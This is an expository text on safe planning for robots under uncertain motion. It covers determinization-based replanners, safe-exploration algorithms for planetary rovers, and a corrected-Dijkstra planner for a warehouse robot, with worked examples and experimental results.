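Control theory offers a stronger argument. Under certain conditions, a controller that ignores noise makes the same choices as one that accounts for it, a result known as *certainty equivalence*. The dynamics must be linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus noise. The cost must be quadratic, and there must be no constraints on the state. The noise must average zero, be independent from step to step, and not depend on the state or the control.

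A robot that follows the centre line of a path shows why this works. It is at distance x from the line and steers by u, but noise w with variance σ² also moves it, so it ends up at x + u + w. The cost is the square of its new distance from the line, plus ru² for the effort of steering, where r is a positive constant. The expected cost is

E[(x + u + w)²] + ru² = (x + u)² + ru² + σ²

The noise adds σ² to the cost, but the robot can't change that by steering, so the best choice is u = −x/(1 + r) at any noise level, including zero. The lowest expected cost is then a multiple of x² plus a constant, so the same argument applies to every earlier step.

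The robot still has to observe its position after each step and recompute u. This is replanning with a deterministic model, which is optimal here.

A safety constraint violates the assumption that the state is unconstrained. Suppose steering is free (r = 0), so the robot always aims for the centre line, and there is a drop half a metre to the right of that line. The noise is normally distributed, and the chance of going over the edge must be at most 5% on each step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot can safely aim for the centre. If the standard deviation is 50 cm, aiming for the centre sends it over the edge 16% of the time. To meet the limit, it has to aim at least 82 cm from the edge, which is 32 cm to the left of the centre line.

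The best place to aim now depends on how large the noise is. A deterministic planner still aims for the centre because the position it predicts is half a metre from the drop, which passes the safety check.

Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty for falling does not make the theorem apply. The penalty jumps from zero to its full value at the edge, so the cost is no longer quadratic. And if a fallen robot can't move, the dynamics are no longer linear.

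### Repairs that keep the fast planner

Researchers have tried to keep most of FF-Replan's speed while giving the planner some information about what can go wrong. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied one such approach, *hindsight optimization*, to these problems. The planner draws a random future, where the outcome of every action at every step is fixed in advance, and uses FF to solve the resulting deterministic problem. It repeats this for many futures and scores each action by how well things go afterwards. Because the outcomes are fixed, FF can no longer pick convenient ones, as it could in the all-outcomes version.

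In the small triangle, about 20% of the futures that follow a move to X begin with a flat tyre there, and FF finds no plan for them. FF always finds a plan after a move to P, so the planner takes the detour. The method outperformed FF-Replan and several other planners on many problems.

It matters that the planner scores each action separately. In their 2007 paper, Yoon and colleagues had outlined a simpler version that solves each future from the current state and picks the most common first move. That version would fail in the triangle because the car reaches X with a sound tyre in 80% of futures, so the direct road would be the most common first move by four to one.

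Even with separate scores, each plan depends on advance knowledge of its sampled future. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor with two doors. Each door independently has a 50% chance of leading to the goal and a 50% chance of leading to a pit. At least one door is good in 75% of sampled futures, and FF always picks a good door if there is one, so the corridor scores 75%. The planner therefore prefers the corridor to a ramp that works 70% of the time, but the robot can't tell the doors apart, so it would succeed in the corridor only half the time.

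Sampling can also miss rare dangers. If a move has a 0.01 probability of triggering a hazard, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 sampled futures includes it. *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan and Veloso, 2012) describes a later fix that always adds the all-outcomes problem to the sample, so every outcome appears at least once. This can reveal an improbable route to the goal, but it is much less useful for warning of hazards, because FF can plan as if it could select the safe outcome of each move.

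Another approach is to plan for likely deviations before the agent acts. RFF, which won the 2008 competition, starts with a plan from the most-likely-outcome model. It then finds states the agent might reach by accident and plans an action for each. It repeats this until the probability of having to replan is at most a chosen limit, ρ.

This limit does not by itself bound risk. With a policy that includes "if in the spill, drive out", the robot needs no new plan when it slips into the spill, but it has still entered an unsafe state. If the policy covers only safe states, the robot must leave the covered states before it can enter an unsafe one, so its risk over the whole run is at most ρ. On the edge of the cliff, the robot would have a 64% chance of leaving the covered states under such a policy, so any reasonable ρ would rule the policy out.

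Trevizan and Veloso's planner, SSiPP, uses the full transition model for every state within a set number of actions of the current state, and an estimate of the remaining cost beyond that. With the best settings for each domain, it did at least as well as FF-Replan on 81.7% of the test problems, and it beat all the other planners on the seven largest triangle tyre-worlds. It worked best there with no estimate, because the available estimates favoured the shortest path. Their proof that repeated runs lead to an optimal policy assumes that the goal stays reachable from every state, so it does not cover problems with dead ends.

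*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) treats determinization as one end of a scale. Its *reduced models* divide the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes, which can occur any number of times, and exceptions, which can occur at most k times in a run. The state includes a counter that starts at k and drops by one with each exception. While the counter is above zero, the planner uses the full transition model. At zero, it considers only primary outcomes and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The 2004 version of FF-Replan corresponds to one primary outcome per action and k = 0.

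In the triangle, k = 1 is enough. If a sound tyre is the primary outcome and a dead end carries a high penalty, the planner accounts for the possibility that a single flat at X would strand the car, and it takes the detour.

This approach can still fail on the cliff. With k = 1 and a high cost for falling, the robot avoids the edge and travels along row 2. But after one slip into row 1, the counter is at zero, and the rest of the plan runs along the edge as if no further slip could happen. If the robot keeps following that plan, it falls in 26% of runs, the same rate as when it replanned with the deterministic model. If it replans after the slip with the counter back at 1, it returns to row 2. Pineda and Zilberstein combine their models with continued planning during the run to handle cases where more than k exceptions occur.

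They also found that the most likely outcome is not always the best one to keep. In the triangle, a deterministic model in which every move causes a flat tyre gives the right answer, because the route with spares is then the only way to reach C. To choose outcomes well, the designer has to compare how the resulting plans perform under the full model.

None of these repairs has solved the problem. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz writes that state-of-the-art replanners still can't guarantee that their solutions lead to the goal, and proposes a planner, CoGNeRe, to provide that guarantee.

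### A determinizing planner from 2025

Roboticists still use determinization. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for robots that know the layout of a building but not where the objects they need are. The planner samples a possible arrangement of the objects, uses a deterministic planner to find a complete plan for it, and adds the whole plan as a branch to a tree of possible futures. It repeats this until planning time runs out, and the robot then takes the action with the best average result.

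Conway and colleagues compared POrTAL in simulation with FF-Replan and with POMCP, which builds its tree one action at a time and finds an optimal policy if it has enough time. In one test, the robot had to find a package and two people in a two-storey building where each lift ride counted as ten actions. FF-Replan always went to the most likely location first. If that was upstairs and the package was not there, it might go straight back down to check the next most likely place. POrTAL weighed the length of the ride against the chance of finding something and needed fewer steps than FF-Replan. When one location was much more likely than the rest, POrTAL with four seconds of planning per action also beat POMCP with sixteen.

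A replanner can recover from errors like a wasted lift ride. In these tests every move succeeded, and the only uncertainty was about where things were. Conway and colleagues have not yet tried the planner on a real robot, and they expect it to do badly when it must plan ahead to avoid dead ends.

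## A rover exploring unknown ground

In the competition problems, the planners had a complete model of where they could get stuck. A rover on another planet has no such model and must find out which ground would trap it without driving onto that ground. It starts in a small area that its operators know to be safe, measures the ground there, and uses the measurements to estimate whether nearby ground is safe. Before each move into new territory, its planner must check that the ground ahead is safe and that the rover can get back. A planner that ignores slips can judge the ground correctly and still send the rover somewhere it may not be able to return from.

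### A way in and a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeMDP for this problem. It lets the rover visit a new cell only if the cell meets three conditions:

- Measurements nearby indicate that the cell is safe.
- The rover can reach it in one move from cells already classified as safe.
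- The rover can return from it to those cells without crossing unsafe ground.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a real elevation map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could not climb slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the area included a crater that it could enter but not leave. Without the third condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path onward. Without the limit on slopes, it drove over the crater's rim and eventually tried to climb a slope that was too steep. With all the conditions, it explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move.

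SafeMDP is designed to map all the safe ground, even if the rover only needs to reach one place. Three years later, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presented GoOSE, which concentrates on the goal. It keeps a pessimistic set of cells, which are safe even if the ground is as bad as the measurements allow, and an optimistic set of cells that might still turn out to be safe. The rover drives only in the pessimistic set and takes measurements that help determine whether the cells on the way to its goal are safe. In 64 simulated Mars scenarios, GoOSE needed about 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path.

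Both algorithms use a deterministic transition model to compute the way in and the way back. The 2016 paper acknowledges that this assumption does not hold for MDPs in general, and it models uncertainty only in the estimate of how safe the ground is. It therefore does not account for the possibility that a rover could skid even with perfect knowledge of the ground.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, came closer to dealing with slips. Their robot does not know in advance where an action leads, so it infers a range of possible outcomes from similar actions in similar states. An action counts as safe only if every outcome in that range is safe. But their model assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one trial is enough to learn it. A rover that can slip might make a move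 successfully a hundred times and skid on the next attempt.

### One slip on a small map

Suppose a rover's base is column A of the map below, and the rover has correctly identified the safe cells. All ground beyond the map is also hazardous, and a rover that enters a hazard is lost.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | base | safe | safe | safe | hazard |
| 2 | base | safe | safe | safe | safe |
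| 1 | base | safe | safe | hazard | hazard |

The rover can move up, down, left or right. With probability 0.9 it lands in the intended cell. Otherwise it still advances one cell but also drifts one cell to the side, with probability 0.05 for each side. A move right from B2, for example, can end in C1, C2 or C3. The rover can also wait, which always works as intended.

If moves never slipped, the rover could reach every safe cell on this map and return. To visit E2, it would drive along row 2 and come back the same way.

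With slips, three moves on that trip can end in a hazard. The move right from C2 ends in D1 with probability 0.05, the move right from D2 ends in E1 or E3 with probability 0.1, and the move left from E2 ends in D1 with probability 0.05. Even if the rover takes no other risks, it is lost on about 19% of trips (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95).

A slip can also break the return guarantee without causing immediate harm. Suppose the rover is in D3 and heads for home by moving down to D2. It can land in C2, D2 or E2, all of which are safe. But every move from E2 is risky. A move left can slip into D1, and any other move heads straight for a hazard. The rover must either wait in E2 forever or move left and accept a 5% chance of being lost. Replanning finds a route home from E2, but it starts with that risky move. Checking the intended cell before each move would not have kept the rover out of E2, because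 the intended cell was D2, which is safe.

### Pruning the map until no slip can leave it

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend GoOSE to moves that slip. Their method builds a *safe set*, a set of allowed states within which the agent can always stay, whichever modelled outcome occurs. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the hazard in each cell and keep the cells that appear safe.
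2. Remove the cells from which a safe return is not certain. The *return operator* does this.
3. Remove the cells that the rover cannot reach without risk. The *arrival operator* does this.
4. Drive to a useful place within the remaining cells, take a measurement, and start again.

**Estimating the hazard.** The first step uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from scattered, noisy measurements. It assumes that nearby places have similar values. For each cell x, it gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The planner turns these into a lower and an upper bound on the hazard:

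μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x)

A larger β makes the planner more cautious. Suppose β is 2 and ground is unsafe when the hazard is above 4. A cell with an estimate of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an upper bound of 3.5, so it counts as safe. A cell further away, with the same estimate but a standard deviation of 1, has bounds of 0.5 and 4.5. The rover can't enter that cell yet, but it may turn out to be safe, so more measurements nearby are worth taking.

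SafeMDP and GoOSE use the same kind of model. The bounds can be wrong, and planning for slips doesn't help if the rover has mistaken a hazard for safe ground. In theory, β should be large enough for the bounds to hold over the whole run, but researchers usually fix it at a smaller value. In the SafeMDP experiment, β was set to give safety at each step, not jointly over all steps, so the small risks add up as they did on the cliff.

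**Making sure of the return.** Let S be the cells already in the safe set, and let I be all the cells that appear safe, including S. A cell x in I passes the return test if there is an action a for which

P(next state is in S | x, a) > 0 and P(next state is in I | x, a) = 1

A cell passes the test if it has an action with some chance of reaching S and no chance of leaving I. When cells pass, the planner adds them to S and tests the rest again, so a cell two moves from the base can pass because it leads to a cell one move away. When no more cells pass, the planner removes the rest from I.

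A cell may have passed because of an outcome that the planner has since removed, so the planner starts again from the base with the smaller I and repeats this until a pass removes nothing.

In the first pass over the small map, B2 passes because a move left always ends in the base. B1 and B3 pass because a move towards row 2 ends in A2, B2 or C2. The cells in column C pass in the same way, one step later. D2 passes with a move left, and D3 passes with a move down, which ends in C2, D2 or E2. E2 fails because every move from it can end in a hazard.

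In the second pass, E2 is no longer in I, so moving down from D3 is no longer acceptable. If the rover moves left from D3, it could drift off the top of the map, so this pass removes D3 too. The third pass removes nothing.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | base | kept | kept | removed in pass 2 | hazard |
| 2 | base | kept | kept | kept | removed in pass 1 |
| 1 | base | kept | kept | hazard | hazard |

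From every remaining cell, the rover has a move that cannot leave the set and has some chance of bringing it closer to the base. Bad luck can delay the return, but the chance that the rover is still not home shrinks towards zero as it keeps trying. Its chance of getting home compounds over repeated moves, just as the risk of falling did on the edge of the cliff, where a fall was inevitable.

The third step works outwards from S to find the cells the rover can reach safely. It keeps a cell if some action from S might land there and every outcome of that action is in the set that passed the return test. It then repeats this check from the enlarged set. This excludes cells that the rover could return from but could not reach without risk.

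The arrival operator removes nothing from the small map. It keeps D2 because the rover can arrive there safely, though only by slipping on a move down from C3. That move can end only in B2, C2 or D2, which are all in the set. The more obvious way in, a move right from C2, is unsafe because it could end in D1.

**Choosing a path.** The method picks places to measure much as GoOSE does. To reach them, it plans and replans using the most likely outcome of each move, as the 2004 version of FF-Replan did. For the guarantee to hold, however, it may use only moves whose possible outcomes all stay within the returnable set. For example, C2 and D2 are both in the set, but the move from one to the other can still end in D1.

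With that restriction, ignoring slips when choosing a path makes the trip slower but not less safe. Vermaelen and Holvoet divide the work the same way, but users of their planner have to manually exclude cells that have no acceptable action. The pruning finds and removes these cells automatically.

### Eighty trials with very slippery ground

Shinde and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square area with hazards such as craters and quicksand. They ran 80 trials across eight layouts. In each trial, the rover started in a known safe region and had to reach a goal without entering ground where the hazard exceeded the limit.

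The ground was extremely slippery. A move ended in the intended cell with probability 0.35 and in each of the two neighbouring diagonal cells with probability 0.325, so the intended cell was only slightly more likely than either diagonal cell.

The baseline was GoOSE with one addition. Before each move, it checked whether the next intended cell appeared safe, and it replanned if not.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety | Average states explored |
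|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE with the added check | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

The added check did not protect the baseline because it covered only an outcome that happens 35% of the time.

These averages give a rough violation rate per state. The baseline had 52 violations in 80 trials while exploring about 45,000 states in total, or about one violation per 870 states (0.12%). The rate is low, even though the rover goes astray on most of its moves, because most cells are not next to a hazard. At that rate, a run of 1,747 states would end in a violation about 87% of the time.

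This estimate assumes constant risk, but the real risk is concentrated near hazards. The number of states may also differ from the number of moves, because a rover can cross the same cell several times. The two methods also explored different ground, so the 87% is only an indication of how the baseline would have fared in longer runs.

Although no violations occurred in the 80 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3.7% per trial (at 95% confidence) if the trials were independent. They shared eight layouts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this bound suggests. The difference between 52 violations and none is still far too large to be due to chance.

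Shinde and colleagues count a higher number of explored states as better, since it shows that the rover survived for longer. It can also be a drawback, because a rover that isn't allowed to use narrow passages may have to explore a lot of ground to find a wide one.

### Continuous ground and rising noise

Real rovers do not move between cells, so Shinde and colleagues also developed a version for continuous positions. Each move covers a distance of 0.5, plus normally distributed noise in both directions. Because the planner can no longer list the possible outcomes, it calculates a mean and a standard deviation for the hazard at the uncertain landing point, and accepts the move if the mean plus β standard deviations is below the limit. It also lowers the limit slightly to allow for the ground the rover crosses between stopping points.

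This check is weaker than the one on the grid. Suppose a move has a 2% chance of ending where the hazard is 10 and otherwise ends where it is 1. The mean is 1.18 and the standard deviation is 1.26, so with β = 2 the upper bound is 3.7. The move passes a limit of 4 even though the planner's model includes the dangerous outcome. After 50 such moves, the chance of at least one violation is 64%.

The continuous version also drops the return requirement, so the rover can get stuck. To reduce this problem, some runs used a relaxed variant that multiplies β by 0.99 whenever the rover has nowhere left to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a place can count as safe even if the model gives it a 7% chance of being unsafe.

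Each method made 425 runs, with a noise variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32).

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety | Neither | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE with the added check | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 172 |
| The same, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% | 180 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% | 267 |
| The same, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 321 |

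The standard version of the new method had about a tenth as many safety violations per state explored as the standard baseline, but its record was no longer perfect. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process, which made the map of the hazard less reliable.

Its main weakness was excessive caution. In almost a quarter of runs, the rover stayed safe but did not reach the goal. Relaxing β eliminated most of these cases but raised the violation rate by three percentage points.

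In a further experiment, Shinde and colleagues raised the noise variance in steps from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, the noise's standard deviation is larger than the move. They repeated the experiment with three settings of the Gaussian process. The new method's violation rate rose more slowly than the baseline's, but the standard version became so cautious that it lost much of its advantage in reaching the goal. The relaxed version had more successes than any other method and fewer violations than either baseline.

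### What the planner has to know about slips

The method for grids needs a complete list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. On the small map, the pruning gives the same result whether the rover drifts on 10% of moves or on 65%. The guarantee can therefore fail if the list omits an outcome, but a wrong nonzero slip rate does no harm.

Adding outcomes to the model as a precaution can make it far too restrictive. Suppose the rover could also drift two cells sideways, once in a million moves. The pruning would then remove every cell outside the base, so the rover would stay safe but never leave. A move left from B2, for instance, could end above or below column A.

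The continuous version must be given the size of the noise. Shinde and colleagues tried different values in another simulation, in which a robot arm had to push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The planner treated the unpredictable contact as random noise, so there was no correct variance to give it. With an assumed variance of 0.000175, the arm succeeded in 45 of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in two. With 0.0002, it succeeded in 42 and tipped none too far. These differences are small but in the expected direction. The deterministic baseline succeeded in 20 trials and tipped a container too far in 28.

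A planner can also try to learn the noise as it goes. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method that starts from a small set of controls known to be safe and expands it as the estimates improve. The last of the eight cases covers transition models learned from data.

Some noise has no maximum size. A normal distribution gives every distance a positive probability, so a rover with normally distributed slips could in principle end up anywhere. If there is any hazard on the map, no set of safe states is certain to contain the rover while it moves. Shinde and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by cutting off the noise at three standard deviations in each direction. Without the cut-off, the rover would slip further than that on about 0.5% of moves. Over 267 moves, there would be a 76% chance of at least one such slip, although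 most of them would probably do no harm.

### Returning with a stated probability

In an older paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that requiring a guaranteed safe return is too strict in most environments, because there is nearly always some very unlikely sequence of events that would wreck the robot. They instead let the user choose a *safety level*, δ. An exploration policy is δ-safe if the robot can get home with probability at least δ when its operators recall it.

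Under this definition, we can no longer sort states into safe and unsafe. On the small map, a single trip to E2 and back succeeds with probability 0.81, so it meets a safety level of 0.8. Two trips succeed with probability only 0.66, which is too low. Whether E2 is acceptable therefore depends on how often the plan sends the rover there. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states. Pruning avoids this problem by allowing no risk from slips, since zero risk remains zero however often the rover repeats a move.

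They also reject two simpler definitions. One would require only that a way home exists in each possible version of the terrain. But if the way home is north in one version and west in the other, the robot can't tell which to take. Hindsight optimization failed for the same reason in the corridor with two doors.

The other definition would average the possible versions into a single transition model. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or permanently stuck, with equal probability. The averaged model treats ignorance about the gate as a new random slip on every attempt. Each attempt then succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

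Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It subtracts a penalty wherever the transition model is uncertain, which ensures that the result never overstates the chance of getting home. This makes the method more cautious than it needs to be. In one of their grid examples, it overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

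They tested it on a simulated area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km and recorded how much the rover learned about the heights of the terrain in 15,000 steps. (The measure is the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.)

| Safety level, δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety constraint learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The others explored more when they were allowed to take more risk. A safety level (δ) of 1 was impossible on this terrain. A rover that used the averaged model did as badly as the one without a constraint, even with δ set to 0.98.

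The definition covers slips, but these experiments did not include any. The heights were uncertain, and a move on a suitable slope always succeeded.

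## A warehouse robot whose shortest path leads past people

Unlike the rover, which had to discover which ground was dangerous, a warehouse robot usually has a map of the shelves and the areas where people work. Its planner can still send it among those people if the planner's model leaves out the chance that a move goes wrong. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) simulated such a robot in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* and found a correction that lets it keep a fast deterministic planner.

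The warehouse is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with blocks of shelves. On each move, the robot has a 0.10 probability of slipping sideways into a neighboring cell, with either side equally likely. The direct route to the goal crosses a picking zone, two columns wide, where people collect goods. Each time the robot enters a cell in the zone, it has a 0.14 probability of contact with a person, which ends the run. It can avoid the zone by taking a longer route near the edge of the warehouse. The robot knows the map but not the penalty for crossing each stretch of floor, so it learns those penalties over 800 runs.

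### The route the fast planner chooses

Many robots find their way with *Dijkstra's algorithm*, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Each possible move has a *weight*, such as its length. The algorithm works backwards from the goal, whose distance is 0. It repeatedly takes the unfinished cell with the smallest known distance, marks that distance as final, and checks whether neighbouring cells can now reach the goal by a shorter route. This works only if no weight is negative, because a negative weight could later lower a distance already marked as final.

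Dijkstra's algorithm produces a complete policy in one pass. Value iteration also produces one, but it takes longer because each update carries information only one step. According to Gaspard and Vladimirsky (2023), in *Monotone Causality in Opportunistically Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, value iteration on a map with n cells takes on the order of n² operations even in favourable cases, while Dijkstra's algorithm takes on the order of n log n. For 1,000 cells, that is roughly a million operations compared with ten thousand.

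The usual deterministic approach, similar to FF-Replan's, sets each weight to the step's average cost and assumes that the robot reaches the intended cell. The weights account for the floor but not for the consequences of ending up in another cell. A move beside the picking zone therefore has the same weight as a move over similar floor far from it, even though one in twenty moves beside the zone ends among people.

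A contact is also a kind of slip, because the move ends in a failure state instead of the intended cell. The deterministic map has no move that leads to that state, so the planner treats the zone as ordinary floor. A route straight through the zone enters two of its cells, so the probability of contact is 1 − 0.86² = 26%, close to the measured rate of 27.3%. Arief and colleagues attribute the contacts to slips into the zone, but based on these figures, the robot seems to have mostly been driving through it as planned.

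### Charging each move for its slips

The correction adds the expected consequences of a slip to the weight of each move. Let V(s) be the expected remaining cost from cell s, as in value iteration, let c(s,a) be the average cost of the step, and let t be the intended cell. The corrected weight is

w(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) − V(t)

The sum is the average remaining cost over the places where the move could end. Subtracting V(t) gives the average change in remaining cost that slipping causes. If the move never slips, the two terms cancel and the weight is the cost of the step.

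Suppose the robot is in an aisle beside the picking zone, each step costs 1, and a contact costs 80, as in the main experiment. The remaining cost is 10 from the cell to the north, 11 from the west and 12 from the south. The cell to the east is in the zone, and the remaining cost there is 9 if the robot enters without a contact. The chance of a contact on entry is 0.14, so the average remaining cost of entering the zone is 0.14 × 80 + 0.86 × 9 = 18.94.

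For a move north, the corrected weight is

1 + (0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.05 × 18.94) − 10 = 1.50

For a move east, it is

1 + (0.9 × 18.94 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 12) − 9 = 10.15

Dijkstra's algorithm compares the moves by adding each move's weight to the remaining cost from the intended cell. With uncorrected weights of 1, north scores 11 and east scores 10, so the robot drives east into the zone. With corrected weights, north scores 11.50 and east scores 19.15, so the robot goes north.

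This works in general because adding V(t) to the corrected weight cancels the −V(t) in the formula, leaving the cost of the step plus the average remaining cost. This is the quantity that value iteration minimises, so the algorithm ranks the moves correctly even though it still treats every move as certain to succeed.

Arief and colleagues prove that one pass with these weights gives an optimal policy under three conditions. The robot must be able to reach the goal from every cell if its moves go as intended, no corrected weight may be negative, and the optimal policy must always aim for a cell with a lower remaining cost than the robot's current cell.

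A weight is negative if the chance of slipping lowers the expected remaining cost by more than the cost of the step. Suppose a step costs 1 and the remaining cost is 30 from the intended cell but 10 from the cells on either side. The weight is then 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −1.

Gaspard and Vladimirsky describe a stricter condition from earlier work, which requires every possible outcome of a move under the optimal policy, including a slip, to lower the remaining cost. Even rare slips usually violate this condition. In a test by Arief's team on 25 maps, it held in every state when there were no slips, but in only 47.3% of states at a slip probability of 0.05. All corrected weights were nonnegative up to a slip probability of 0.30, and about 93% still were at 0.45. Both conditions depend on the optimal remaining costs, so a designer can't simply check them before planning.

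The formula also needs those remaining costs, which are what the planner is trying to find. The full method, called DORA (Dijkstra Oracle Reduced-cost Algorithm), solves this by improving an estimate. Before each run, it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the cost of each step from earlier runs, with lower estimates for moves the robot has rarely tried, so that it explores them.
2. Calculate the corrected weights from the current estimates of the remaining costs, and replace any negative weight with zero.
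3. Run Dijkstra's algorithm and move the estimates 40% of the way towards its results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run three times, then use the latest policy for the run.

### Contacts over 800 runs

The table compares DORA, DORA without the correction, and two versions of value iteration. *Regret* is the amount by which the total cost over the 800 runs exceeds that of an optimal policy. All figures are averages over ten warehouses with different floor costs. The contact figures are expected values calculated from each policy, so they are not whole numbers.

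| Planner | Final contact rate | Contacts during learning | Regret | Planning operations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 1.6% | 12.7 | 203 | 15,084 |
| DORA without the correction | 27.3% | 219.4 | 4,806 | 772 |
| Value iteration, given the transition model | 1.6% | 12.7 | 203 | 164,801 |
| Value iteration, learning the transition model | 1.7% | 20.5 | 1,906 | 196,094 |

DORA did as well as value iteration with the true transition model, using about an eleventh of the computation. This advantage grew with the size of the map. But DORA needs about 20 times as many operations as the uncorrected planner, because it makes extra passes and averages over slips.

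The uncorrected planner did not become safer with experience. Its contact rate of 27.3% would give 218 contacts over 800 runs, almost exactly the number that occurred during learning. The planner could not learn from those contacts because its weights had no way to represent them.

DORA's contact rate was also steady at about 1.6%. It seems to have had information about the danger from the start. Arief and colleagues list only the slip probability and the map as what DORA needs to be given about how the robot moves, but the correction also requires the probability of contact in the zone. The second version of value iteration had to learn the transition model and had about eight more contacts.

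Even the optimal policy in this test has a contact rate of 1.6%. Each move beside the zone has a 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% chance of ending in a contact, so two or three such moves are enough to produce this rate. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one contact is 80%. The policy is optimal for a contact penalty of 80, which may not be the right penalty for hitting a person.

The correction also helped in two other tests with failure states, each with 400 runs. One was a ten-by-ten grid with two hazardous cells and a slip probability of 0.3. In the other, a drone had to cross an area without meeting an agent that moved at random on the ground.

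| Test | Planner | Final failure rate | Failures during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | DORA | 6.1% | 25.1 |
| Grid world | Without the correction | 12.6% | 57.2 |
| Drone | DORA | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Drone | Without the correction | 19.7% | 83.9 |

The noise came from the ground agent, not from the drone's moves, and it made some of the corrected weights negative. With the true remaining costs and the negative weights set to zero, Dijkstra's algorithm gave a policy that cost 5.8% more than the optimum. DORA's own estimates gave a policy within 1% of the optimum, but the proof does not explain why.

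### A small loss in cost, a large loss in safety

The 25-map test had no picking zone, so slips could make a run less efficient but not cause a contact. At the worst slip probability, runs with uncorrected weights were 7.1% worse than the optimum on average, and about twice that on the worst tenth of maps. An engineer who tested the planner only in such a warehouse might reasonably accept this loss in return for the speed. With a picking zone, the same kind of weights led to 17 times as many contacts.

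Total cost is a poor guide to safety even when it includes a penalty for contacts, because savings elsewhere can offset the penalty. In the main experiment, the final uncorrected policy's cost was only 5.8 higher per run than the optimal policy's. Its additional contacts added about 20.6 per run (0.257 × 80), so its other costs must have been nearly 15 lower, both because it took a shorter route and because a contact ends the run early.

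The choice of route also depends on the penalty for a contact. If the penalty were below about 57, the route through the zone would score better overall, and a planner with perfectly corrected weights would choose it. The cliff example had a similar threshold.

### A budget for contacts

Arief and colleagues therefore added a version in which the user sets a risk bound, Δ, on the probability that a run ends in a contact. It adds another term to each weight:

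λ · (−log(1 − p))

Here p is the estimated probability of a contact on that move, and λ is the *price of risk*, which converts risk into cost and is derived in the Mars landing case. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, as in Little and Thiébaux's determinization, but this term penalizes only contacts, not every outcome that is less than certain. For example, if the contact probability is 0.16 per cell, two cells in the zone have survival terms of 0.174 each. Their sum, 0.349, is −log(0.84²), and 0.84² is the 71% chance of getting through both cells without a contact.

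Researchers who check programs for errors use the same technique. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) gives each transition a weight of −log P, so the shortest path is the most probable way for a system to fail.

The sum describes the risk of the planned route, and a slip can put the robot on a different one. DORA therefore adjusts λ after each run according to what actually happened:

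λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + (300/√k) · (contactₖ − Δ)

contactₖ is 1 if run k ended in a contact and 0 otherwise, and λ stays between 0 and 300. With Δ = 0.1, a contact on run 100 raises λ by 27, and a run without one lowers it by 3, so nine safe runs cancel one contact. If contacts happen more often than once in ten runs, λ tends to rise, and the planner shifts towards safer routes.

In this test, the cost of a contact was only 25, so without a budget, the lowest-cost policy took the robot through the zone and had a contact rate of 30.7%. As the budget fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1%, and the average cost of a run rose by about half, from 22.41 to 33.99.

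### Why the budget holds only on average

At budgets between these extremes, the robot mixes routes, as in the hall with two spills. Suppose the route through the zone costs 22 and ends in a contact on 30% of runs, while the detour costs 34 and does so on 1%. With a budget of 15%, a robot that always uses the same route must take the detour. A robot that crosses the zone on 48% of runs and takes the detour on the rest also meets the budget, at an average cost of 28.2.

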